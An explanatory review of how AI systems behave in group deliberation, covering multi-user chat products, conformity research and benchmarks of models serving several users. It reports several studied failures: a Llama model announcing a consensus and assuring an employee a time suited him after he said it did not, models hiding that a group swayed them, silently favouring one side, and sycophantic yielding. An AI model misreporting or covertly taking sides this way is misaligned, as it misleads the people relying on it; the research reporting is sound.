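# How AI behaves in group deliberation, and how to measure its effects on the group

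## What changes when an AI talks to a group

Group deliberation is a discussion in which several people exchange reasons and information before making a shared decision or judgment. Juries, hiring committees, medical teams and families planning a holiday all deliberate. The term is narrower than "discussion", which can mean any exchange of speech or writing. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, reserve "deliberation" for structured discussions in which people share opinions, and distinguish it from debate, which is organised and competitive.

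Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in group discussions. Most research on chatbots has assumed a single user, in which case the main design problem is what to say. *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)* (2024), a design for a group chatbot, points out that a model in a group also needs a way to determine when to respond and whom to answer. Even a model that responds at the right times can still bias the group's decision.

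### Three roles for a model

A facilitator runs the discussion but has no vote in the decision. For example, when a school's parents' committee meets online to decide how to spend the money from a fair, a model might post the agenda, invite the two members who have not yet spoken to contribute, and warn the group when ten minutes remain. Facilitation is broader than moderation, which in computer science usually means flagging or removing unwanted posts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator built for an experiment. It summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members, and, when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, played devil's advocate, which comes close to taking a side.

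A model can also write on the group's behalf. Suppose sixty residents comment on a proposed cycle lane. The model could write a summary that condenses their comments into one page for the council, or a joint statement for the residents to endorse as their common position. In both cases, most readers will read only the model's text and not the original comments.

A participant agent joins the discussion as a member and states its own views. For example, three friends choosing between two flats ask the chatbot in their group chat what it thinks, and it argues for the cheaper one. The chatbot may have no formal vote, but everyone in the chat reads its opinion.

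One product can fill all three roles in a single afternoon. Who receives the AI's messages also matters. Córdova and colleagues distinguish a private assistant, which each member brings and only that member reads, from an assistant that the whole group shares. A shared assistant shows everyone the same messages at once, while private assistants may tell each member something different.

### Where groups already use AI

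Consumer products for group chats with an AI came and went quickly. On 23 October 2025 Microsoft announced Groups, which let up to 32 people share a conversation with its Copilot assistant. Microsoft (2025) said Copilot would summarise threads, propose options, tally votes and split up tasks, which is much of the work of a committee's chair and secretary. On 13 November OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later it began extending the feature worldwide. A user could invite up to twenty people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the company had taught the model to follow the conversation and stay quiet when the context did not call for a reply. One of the uses it suggested was settling a friendly debate with "an impartial referee".

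Both companies began to withdraw these features within a year. OpenAI announced in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that nobody could create or join a new group chat from 9 July 2026, and said it was simplifying the product. Microsoft announced in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* that the account updates removing Copilot's version would start on 18 August 2026. Microsoft said it wanted to focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions". Neither company cited any effect on the groups. Low demand may have contributed. When OpenAI launched its pilot, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users still preferred to talk to AI one-on-one.

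Some consumer apps still offer shared AI assistants for group chats. Wabi, led by Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, opened one to the public on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. It is unclear whether WhatsApp still does. In September, The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported complaints from users that Meta's assistant no longer answered in their groups, but WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

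At work the trend is the opposite. Microsoft previewed a meeting agent called Facilitator for Teams in November 2024, and Microsoft (2025) scheduled its general release for the second half of September 2025. The agent posts the agenda in the meeting chat, asks for goals if it finds no agenda, runs a visible timer, takes notes that all participants can edit, and lists decisions and open questions. Microsoft says only an organiser or presenter can switch it on or off. In October 2025 the company added a way to turn a private Copilot conversation into a group chat. *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Herskowitz, 2025) explains that the person who starts the chat picks which earlier messages to carry over. This protects privacy, but it also means that one member's questions and the model's answers can set the starting point for everyone else.

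Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in beta on 23 June 2026, comes closer to being a member of the group. It places Claude in channels of the workplace chat service Slack, where everyone in a channel shares a single Claude. Anyone there can give it a task, and it retains relevant information from the channel. If an administrator allows what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls "ambient" behaviour, Claude also posts without being asked, flagging information it rates as relevant and following up on threads that have gone quiet. Such an assistant influences what a team pays attention to, even if nobody thinks of the channel as a place for deliberation.

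Civic platforms are older than any of these products. Taiwan held a consultation on Uber in 2015 using Pol.is, which groups participants by which short statements they agree with. Barcelona's city council launched its participation platform, Decidim, in 2016. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, also list Consider.it, deliberation.io and Asembl. Such platforms limit how often a person may comment, show how opinion is spread, or require people to engage with others' views before adding their own. Language models could extend them to far larger groups by summarising and translating thousands of contributions. A citizens' assembly, by comparison, typically has 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues want models to do this work, but warn that models' summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

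### What a test with one user cannot contain

In a one-on-one evaluation, evaluators score a model's answers to a single user or that user's reaction. They can test whether the model gets its facts right, whether the user finds it helpful, and whether it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Much of this carries over to groups, since a model that invents facts for one user may well do the same for several. But with only one user, evaluators can't measure disagreement among users, unequal speaking time, the influence of one member on another, or a collective outcome.

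Suppose five members of a housing co-operative must spend their savings on either the roof or the heating. If each consults a chatbot alone and it praises their reasoning, every evaluation will record a satisfied user. In a shared chat, praise for the roof counts against the heating, so there may be no reply that pleases everybody. An evaluator who wants a satisfaction score then has to decide whose satisfaction to count.

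Unequal speaking time is also a problem only in groups, because a single user takes every human turn. In the co-operative, one member may write half the messages and another none. A chatbot that answers whoever addresses it will then give most of its replies to the most talkative member. Members may also differ in status. Korre and colleagues describe how higher-status speakers can control the flow of a discussion, and how lower-status speakers tend to adopt their linguistic style.

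A model can affect people it never talked to, because group members influence each other. Suppose the chatbot persuades the treasurer in private, and the treasurer then persuades two neighbours. A test that looked only at the treasurer's conversation would count one changed mind instead of three.

Finally, an AI can shift the likely outcome of a group vote much more than it shifts any one member's vote. Suppose each of the five members is equally likely to vote for the roof or the heating, so the roof wins half the time. The chatbot's wording then raises each member's chance of choosing the roof from 50% to 60%, a shift that a small study of single users could easily miss. If the members vote independently, the roof's chance of winning rises to 68%. In an assembly of 101 people, it rises to about 98%. Real members listen to one another, so their votes are not independent, and we can't tell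 from scores on separate conversations whether discussion would weaken or strengthen the chatbot's effect.

### How members of a group move one another

Conformity means giving up one's own earlier or solitary judgment for the one that the majority states. In the best-known experiment on it, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch placed a participant in a group of people who seemed to be fellow volunteers but worked for him. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but on certain rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong one. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When a single other person gave the correct answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%, according to the summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). Conformity also depends on who the majority are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 study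 by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answer came from the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it came from an opposing group.

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named two reasons people conform, and psychologists still use their terms. Under normative influence, a person goes along to be accepted or to avoid looking foolish, and may privately think the majority is wrong. Under informational influence, a person treats the others' answers as evidence and may come to doubt their own. A secret ballot weakens normative influence but does little against informational influence, since the voter has already heard what everyone else believes.

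Minorities can influence majorities too. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six that included two confederates, who called the slides green. When the confederates said "green" every time, the real participants said it on about 8% of trials. When the confederates were inconsistent, the figure was close to 1%. Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence through consistency. He later argued that majorities mostly obtain public agreement while minorities change what people privately think, though attempts to replicate that second claim have had mixed results.

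Groups also reach premature consensus, settling on an early favourite before they have weighed the alternatives. This can happen without any pressure to agree. If the first two speakers agree, the third may see no reason to mention a drawback that nobody else knows about. Córdova and colleagues treat premature consensus as one of several common failures of group decisions, alongside information overload and discussions that a few people dominate.

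Group polarisation is the tendency of a group's average opinion to move further in the direction it already leaned. This differs from the everyday sense of "polarisation", in which two camps drift apart. Members who start out mildly in favour of a plan often end up strongly in favour, partly because most of the arguments they hear support it, and partly because people like to hold the group's view slightly more strongly than the norm. But Enríquez and colleagues cite studies of organised deliberative forums in which participants became more moderate. Those forums recruit a cross-section of the public and use trained facilitators, so who is in the group and how the discussion is run probably explain much of the difference.

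### What makes a deliberation good

Whether a model's effect on a group is welcome depends on what the deliberation is for. Accuracy matters when there is a right answer, as when a jury decides who committed a crime. Finding that answer often requires members to share facts that only they hold, which researchers study with hidden profile tasks. Equal voice means that each member has the same chance to contribute and be heard. Fair weight for minorities concerns the result. If three of ten members object to a plan, a report that omits their objection gives the other seven more than their share of the weight. Legitimacy is a decision's standing with the people who must live with it, including those who lost. Enríquez and colleagues note that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive.

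These values can conflict. If only one of the co-operative's five members, a roofer, has inspected the roof, equal speaking time gives four-fifths of the discussion to people who haven't. Giving extra attention to a minority makes the group more accurate when the minority is right, but may make it less accurate when the minority is wrong. To get the last signatures on a joint statement, the group may drop the point that mattered most to two of its members.

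The sharpest conflict may be between accuracy and legitimacy. A capable model could often improve a group's decision by telling members what to choose. Enríquez and colleagues object to this in civic settings, where they think AI should support citizens' judgment and never replace it, because people change their preferences and justify their views to each other by deliberating themselves. Theirs is a position paper, and a surgical team might reasonably rank accuracy and legitimacy differently during an operation. Enríquez and colleagues also reject user satisfaction as the standard, since people may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive argument. If they are right, a group could rate an assistant highly for behaviour that made its deliberation worse.

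## Serving several people at once

Before a model can give the members of a group an equal voice, it has to treat them as separate people. It must track who said what, keep each person's wishes separate so that it doesn't apply one member's budget to everyone, and show each member only the information they are allowed to see. It also needs a rule for choosing between wishes that conflict.

Standard training supplies no such rule. As Yang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), chat models learn from conversations in which every human message carries the same label, "user". When several people write to one model, the software around it typically joins their messages under that label and adds their names as ordinary text. Developers also usually train a reward model to give each answer a single quality score, and then train the chat model to earn high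 scores. A single score can't show that one member loves an answer and another hates it.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues replace the single score with one per person when a model serves a group. With three users, the model should choose the action that maximizes w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃, within any limits on authority and privacy. Each U measures how well the action serves one user, and each w is the weight that user gets, which someone has to set. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work for different people, lets those people settle a conflict when nobody has authority over the others by agreeing, applying a policy they chose beforehand, or going to an arbiter they all accept.

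### Remembering who said what

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI memory systems can attribute facts and beliefs to the right speaker. A memory system stores information from long conversations and retrieves the relevant parts when someone asks a question. The researchers had GPT-5 write workplace discussions among characters with different roles. About a quarter of the replies challenge an earlier point, and the characters sometimes reverse a decision. Each test question comes from a particular character, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a unit of text to one colleague and a login credential to another.

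The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of questions correctly. BM25, an old keyword-search method that works on the raw messages, reached 43.2% and beat four of the five purpose-built memory systems. No system exceeded 28% on questions about changed decisions, or 38% on questions about terms whose meaning depends on the speaker. These scores probably understate everyday performance, since the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had failed. The memory systems also processed the messages with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Still, BM25's results suggest that most of the memory systems lost information that the raw messages contained.

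Many memory systems overwrite an older statement when a newer one conflicts with it. With one user this often makes sense, because people change their minds. In a group it can erase a disagreement. If Ruth writes that the budget is £100 and Tom later writes that it is £50, the system may keep only Tom's figure because it is newer.

### Following a rule that someone has supplied

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of three workplace scenarios with simulated employees. In the first, employees of different rank send conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about it. The researchers told the models to follow the higher-ranking person in any conflict and scored them out of 100, with penalties for accepting requests they should refuse and for refusing requests they should accept.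 Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9, but GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1.

Models also made errors when carrying out the chosen requests. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the requirements when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The presence of other users doesn't fully explain such errors. When the researchers showed four models only the requests of the highest-ranking users, one at a time, two models improved by 6 and 11 points, one barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse.

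In the second scenario, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only certain employees may see. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only 60.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 84.1% of the time, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A one-on-one evaluation could be very misleading about how a model behaves in a group. GPT-5.2 leaked secrets in 32% of episodes when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also present. It served nearly all authorised users who were alone with it, but only about 60% of those who shared the conversation with others.

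Ordinary conversation poses privacy problems too. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), researchers gave an agent the profiles of both people in a conversation. With the profiles, the agent responded about the right person more often, but it also used more details that person had not revealed, so it could tell one person what the other had chosen not to say.

Scheduling a meeting was the hardest of the Muses-Bench scenarios. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, and Llama-3-70B in 22.9%. In one conversation, Llama proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and an employee, Rupert, replied that this was impossible. Llama announced a consensus on that time anyway and assured Rupert that it worked for him. The researchers also had a single organiser answer for everyone from the same calendars, to find out how much of the difficulty came from having several speakers. Success rose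 by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested this way.

### Whose side a model takes without a rule

Most group chats have no official ranking of members. Yang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that without an explicit rule, models may favour "assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives". Their experiments did not test this, because they all gave the models explicit rules. For example, some unauthorised users pressed the model for confidential information, but it had a list of who was allowed to see it. No study appears to have tested directly whether a model serving several users sides with the majority, the last speaker or the most insistent one. Separate research covers conformity to a stated majority, while the evidence on last speakers and insistent ones comes from related problems.

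In one-on-one conversations, many models come to agree with a user who keeps insisting. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, counted how many turns of pressure it took before 17 models agreed with the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's view whether or not it is right, was common, though larger models and models trained to reason were less sycophantic. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models abandoned correct answers more often when a user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. A persistent member of a group may sway a model in the same way, unless others object just as often.

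Evidence about the last speaker is weaker because it comes from one transcript, which can't establish a tendency. In that transcript, from *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a Qwen model received five conflicting instructions from different sources, noted the conflict, and followed the current user's request because it was the most immediate.

Models respond strongly to which side a user claims as their own. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 60 disputes in which a user presented both positions and labelled one "my side". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.3 logits on average, enough to move a model from 1% to 99% support for the same position. In a group chat, each position is someone's side, so this bias might favour whoever asks the model to judge.

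The closest test with two users is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org and ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with users played by models. The four Qwen and Llama models tested endorsed left-leaning users' arguments more readily than right-leaning users'. The gap persisted when two opponents shared one conversation, even though the researchers balanced who spoke first. Repeated exchanges made the models more receptive but did not remove the gap. Training on different political texts could largely erase or reverse it.

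Status also affects how models treat people, but it doesn't always favor the same side. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) gave six models a dispute in which a student and a professor each accused the other of striking first. The models tended to protect the student when the student had a bruised face and a medical report, but this advantage reversed or disappeared when the professor had them instead. Muses-Bench (Yang, Zhu and colleagues) gave junior employees the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles. Three of four models did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

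Users may not notice when a model has taken a side. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as advocate for the buyer and advocate for the seller. When asked directly, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time, but while doing ordinary tasks they pointed it out in only 22% of responses. In 45% of responses they followed one role and dropped the other, and 35% of apparent compromises still leaned to one side. The order of the roles made little difference. The conflicting demands came from one prompt, so models might be more open about disagreements between actual people.

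### Plans for people who will and won't compromise

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on planning 650 trips for simulated groups. The travellers are based on real user profiles, and each has private preferences at four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. Only some travellers can compromise. The model has to ask about preferences in a group chat, seek concessions where needed, and produce one itinerary. It may also split the group for part of the trip, but doing so lowers its score.

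Most models failed at the first step, recording the travellers' preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 64% of them correctly, and no other model exceeded 31%. No model averaged above 55% on fairness, measured as the least satisfied traveller's score divided by the most satisfied traveller's. At most 12% of any model's itineraries passed all the checks on transport, lodging, timing and cost. GPT-5.1 ranked second when another model judged how well each had handled the discussion, but only fifth on how well its plans satisfied the group.

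A model that learns everyone's preferences still has to choose a rule for combining them. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) offers five in a simulator for group travel: majority vote, unanimity, a single decider, highest total score, and "least misery", which favours the plan that leaves the unhappiest person least unhappy. Suppose three friends are planning a Saturday. Ruth insists on a mountain hike. Tom slightly prefers a museum but will accept anything. Ines, who has a bad knee, has said nothing. The table shows the score out of ten that each friend would give to three plans, along with the average and the fairness ratio that Cheng and colleagues use.

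| Plan | Ruth (firm) | Tom (flexible) | Ines (silent) | Average | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6.0 | 10% |
| Museum | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 33% |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 100% |

If Ruth is the single decider, they hike. *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for assistants with several users, would give the same result if Ruth had the highest authority, because it follows other people's requests only when they are compatible with hers. The museum has the highest total rating, and the lake is the least-misery choice. If each friend accepts any plan that they rate at 5 or more, only the lake wins unanimous approval. But all three plans would win a majority, so the result depends on which one the assistant puts to a vote.

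If the assistant never asks Ines, it counts only Ruth's and Tom's ratings, and the hike has both the highest total and the highest minimum. Maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum would have protected Ines to different degrees, but now both rules lead to the hike, which she rates at 1. In this case, asking Ines matters more than which of the two rules the assistant uses.

Another problem is that an assistant that aims for quick agreement will keep asking Tom to give way, since Ruth won't. Cheng and colleagues score satisfaction against the preferences that remain after a compromise, so once Tom gives up the museum, leaving it out doesn't lower the plan's score. Their fairness ratio also doesn't measure how satisfied the friends are overall, so a plan that all three rated at 2 would score 100%.

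Agreement can also hide dissatisfaction. When Kikuta gave travellers played by models conflicting preferences, 94% of meetings still ended in consensus, but 11.3% of the travellers had a satisfaction score of 4 or less out of 10. In one meeting, the others kept rejecting the proposals of a traveller called Elena until she gave in to end the discussion, and she rated the final plan at 3.

### Can models stand in for group members?

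All of these group benchmarks use models to play the human members or write their messages. This makes it practical to repeat a conversation hundreds of times, but the results depend on which model plays the people. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model behind their simulated employees, success at scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points for the three assistants they retested, while privacy scores changed little. Rankings within one simulation may therefore be more informative than the absolute scores, at least for tasks that involve negotiation.

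Simulated people also follow unusual rules. Cheng and colleagues forbade their travellers from volunteering preferences, so that a good score would reflect the assistant's questions and not the travellers' helpfulness. Real friends often interrupt with preferences nobody asked about. Simulated conversations may also read like real ones even if the simulated people don't behave like real people. Yang, Lai and colleagues found that their synthetic chats resembled real ones on most of six qualities, such as naturalness and coherence, but they used GPT-5 as the judge. Kikuta found that more conflict led to longer discussions, as one would expect among people, but ran no human groups for comparison.

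Members of a simulated deliberation have to be persuadable for the right reasons, and models may not change their minds as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares which features of a post and a reply are associated with a change of mind in people and in models. The patterns differed when the model answered as the person being persuaded. They were more similar when it predicted someone else's reaction, but then the models mostly predicted that nobody would change their mind. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier studies in which groups of models behaved differently from human groups and model-played participants failed to capture how conflicts develop.

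For this reason, Liu and colleagues developed their facilitator, GUIDE, from real conversations. They recruited 432 people in teams of three. Each team held an open discussion, negotiated over real money and chose a charity. A facilitator guided them, following prompts the researchers had written for each task. A model then read the transcripts, participants' ratings and outcomes, and drafted facilitation rules. A second model, calibrated against human judgments, compared each version of the rules with the previous one. The process produced 53 rules without changing the underlying facilitator model. Some dealt with people leaving midway, which the researchers' prompts had not covered.

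The judging model rated GUIDE's choices better than those of the original facilitators 61.4% of the time on conversations held back for testing, counting ties as half. The gains with people were smaller. Across 154 new teams, average reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and comfort with speaking rose from 4.63 to 4.69. GUIDE also used 29% fewer words. Agreement on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and valid divisions of the money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the study doesn't rule out a real loss.

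Liu and colleagues compared two successive studies and did not randomly assign teams to facilitators. People in the second study also started with lower expectations of AI facilitators, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result. The researchers acknowledge that participants can give weaker ratings to a facilitator that wins the judging model's comparisons. The model scored each decision separately, so it could favor silence at every turn without accounting for how a long silence felt to the group.

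## How models yield to a majority

When a model joins a discussion as a participant agent, the other members may all agree with one another and disagree with it. Most of what researchers know about how models respond comes from adaptations of Asch's line experiment in which the researchers script the other members' answers as a few lines of text. Other studies let several models discuss a question freely and compare the result with a simple vote. None of these experiments included human members, so they don't show how people would react to the model.

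### The standard test

Soffer and colleagues ran a typical version of the test. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. One question described a student who proposed that a plant gains mass in proportion to its daily hours of light, and asked how to classify this proposal. If the model correctly answered "a hypothesis", the researchers asked again in a new conversation, this time including the answers of seven other participants, who all chose "a theory". The model couldn't see its earlier answer, and the researchers had switched off the randomness in its output, so a change of answer was very likely due to the other participants' answers.

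The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up for the majority's wrong one:

conformity rate = (questions right alone, then answered with the majority's wrong answer) ÷ (questions right alone)

Suppose a model answers 50 questions alone and gets 40 right. Facing a unanimous wrong majority, it keeps 30 of those 40 answers, switches to the majority's answer on 8, and gives some other wrong answer on 2. Its conformity rate is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. The 10 questions it got wrong alone are excluded because the model might have made the same mistake without any peers. Some researchers count every switch from right to wrong, which here gives 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

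Scripted peers let researchers control how many group members are wrong and what they say. But these peers usually give only an answer, and they can't respond to objections or change their minds, so the test leaves out most of what happens in real deliberation.

### BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning and language questions with five protocols. In Raw, the model answers alone. In the other four, it answers last, after six scripted peers. The peers all give the right answer in Correct Guidance and the same wrong answer in Wrong Guidance. Trust and Doubt add a record of earlier questions that the group has discussed, five by default. In Trust, the peers were right on the earlier questions but are wrong on the final one, and in Doubt the reverse is true.

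The table shows the share of questions that models answered correctly alone but incorrectly under each protocol. The average covers the largest model from each of five families, including GPT-4o and Llama3.1-405B.

| Protocol | Peers' earlier answers | Peers' final answer | Llama3-70B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Guidance | none | wrong | 14.7% | 23.5% |
| Trust | right | wrong | 44.4% | 31.3% |
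| Doubt | wrong | right | 69.9% | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the Doubt figures measure how often a model rejected the group's answer, because the peers were right in the final round. Llama3-70B's 69.9% therefore shows how strongly it distrusted peers who had been wrong before. It conformed to a wrong majority 14.7% of the time without a shared history, and 44.4% of the time when the peers had been right before.

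This matters for BenchForm's best-known result on group size, which was measured under Doubt. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. With plain wrong answers and no history, majority size had little effect on Llama3-70B but a large effect on Qwen2-72B. GPT-4o under Trust is a clearer example of a wrong majority losing influence as it shrinks. Its rate fell from 37.9% with six wrong peers to 17.3% with three.

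In Asch's experiments, one dissenter freed most people from the majority's influence, but in BenchForm a single dissenter sometimes increased conformity. When one of the six peers gave the right answer under Trust, Llama3.1-405B's conformity rate rose from 15.3% to 29.7%, and Qwen2-72B's rose from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse, but their design allows another explanation. To create the dissenter, they also reversed that peer's record, so the one member who was now right had been wrong on all the earlier questions, and a model might reasonably ignore such a member.

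Models also often fail to acknowledge the group's influence when they explain their answers. Weng and colleagues asked models to explain their choices in cases where the group had apparently swayed them. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, GPT-4o in only 17 of 258, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that models that yield can still represent the premise they started from. This trace was much weaker in a Llama model, which yielded 90% of the time, than in Qwen3.5-4B, which yielded 8% of the time. A model may therefore agree publicly while still holding its original view in some form, much as people do under normative influence.

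### Whose majority it is

In the 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, people conformed more when the majority came from their own group. Soffer and colleagues tested whether models do too. They gave 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, nine tasks that ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to logical deduction. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When nobody had a group label, the average conformity rate was 13.3%.

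The researchers then added a sentence that assigned the model to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of that group or of another. The groups were AIs and humans in one version, families of models in another, and "Blue" and "Green" in the third. Averaged over the three versions, conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it belonged to the other group. The drop was largest with the colours, where a Blue model followed a Green majority only 4.2% of the time. The colours gave the model no information about who was right, so this drop isn't a sign of better judgment.

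Human majorities were an exception. Models followed a wrong majority 11.8% of the time when it was labelled as human and 17.4% of the time when it was labelled as AI. The rate for human majorities was not significantly different from the unlabelled baseline, possibly because models assume unlabelled participants are human.

Soffer and colleagues also replaced one of the seven wrong peers with an ally who gave the right answer. The table shows the resulting conformity rates.

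| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority had almost no effect, but an ally from the opposite group strengthened the existing tendency. If the model's own group was wrong and an outsider gave the right answer, the model became more likely to follow its group. One explanation is that mixed labels draw attention to the boundary between the groups. In the version with AIs and humans, a correct human ally raised conformity to the AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%. So if several AI agents approve a faulty budget and the only person in the discussion objects, the objection might slightly strengthen an AI member's support for the budget.

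Labels that suggest reliability had larger effects. Conformity rose to 23.5% when the researchers described both the model and the wrong majority as having safety credentials, and to 35.8% when the one correct peer lacked those credentials. The models could not check these labels, so anyone who can write them can influence the result.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the unlabelled baseline from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. With reasoning, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 8.1% of the time and one from the other group 5.6% of the time, neither significantly different from the new baseline. An outsider's correct answer no longer backfired on average.

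### Why the rates differ so much

Soffer and colleagues' baseline of 13.3% and BenchForm's much higher 69.9% measure different things. The closest match to that baseline in BenchForm is Wrong Guidance, where the five large models averaged 23.5%. Both studies count only questions that the model got right alone, so this doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Several other differences between the studies probably help explain why their results differ. BenchForm counts any switch to a wrong answer, while Soffer and colleagues count only switches to the majority's answer. BenchForm's peers state their choice with phrases such as "I'd stand by", while Soffer and colleagues' peers give only a letter. BenchForm also leaves some randomness in the models' output, so a model may change a few answers by chance. Finally, BenchForm uses only questions chosen for difficulty, while Soffer and colleagues include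 easier ones. No experiment has measured how much each difference contributes.

The difficulty of the question may be the biggest factor in whether a model yields. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with the same scripted peers on three sets of questions. When four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 54.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without answer options. In 84% to 89% of these switches, the models adopted the peers' answer, so they rarely switched at random.

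Some of the correct answers that models abandon were lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it has little basis for keeping such an answer when peers disagree. To exclude most guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer. Models still abandoned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when they faced four wrong peers.

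Larger models are more independent in some studies but not in others. In BenchForm, the small version of Qwen2 kept 19.6% of its correct answers under both Trust and Doubt, while the large version kept 57.6%. But Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and size among models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. These results may be compatible if, as Soffer and colleagues suggest, larger models conform less mainly because they can solve more of the questions. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for other models.

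Model size may also explain the conflicting results on dissenters. When the dissenter had no group label, Soffer and colleagues found no effect on average, but all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while some smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept the wrong answer until the correct peers approached a majority. Hussain and Nielbo, who tested no very small models, found that one correct dissenter among four peers cut conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had no clear effect.

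### Frontier models

Most of these models are now old or small. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna's most common choice was "relentless". The researchers then offered the model this word, a competing word and two poor options, and told it that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked whichever of the first two words it chose less often on its own.

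All six models moved towards the group. When the model often produced both words on its own, a single participant raised the share of answers that matched the group by 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. The increase with ten ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect. The average shift was 30 points when the group chose a word that the model never produced on its own but that meant nearly the same as its usual answer, and zero when the group's word had a very different meaning.

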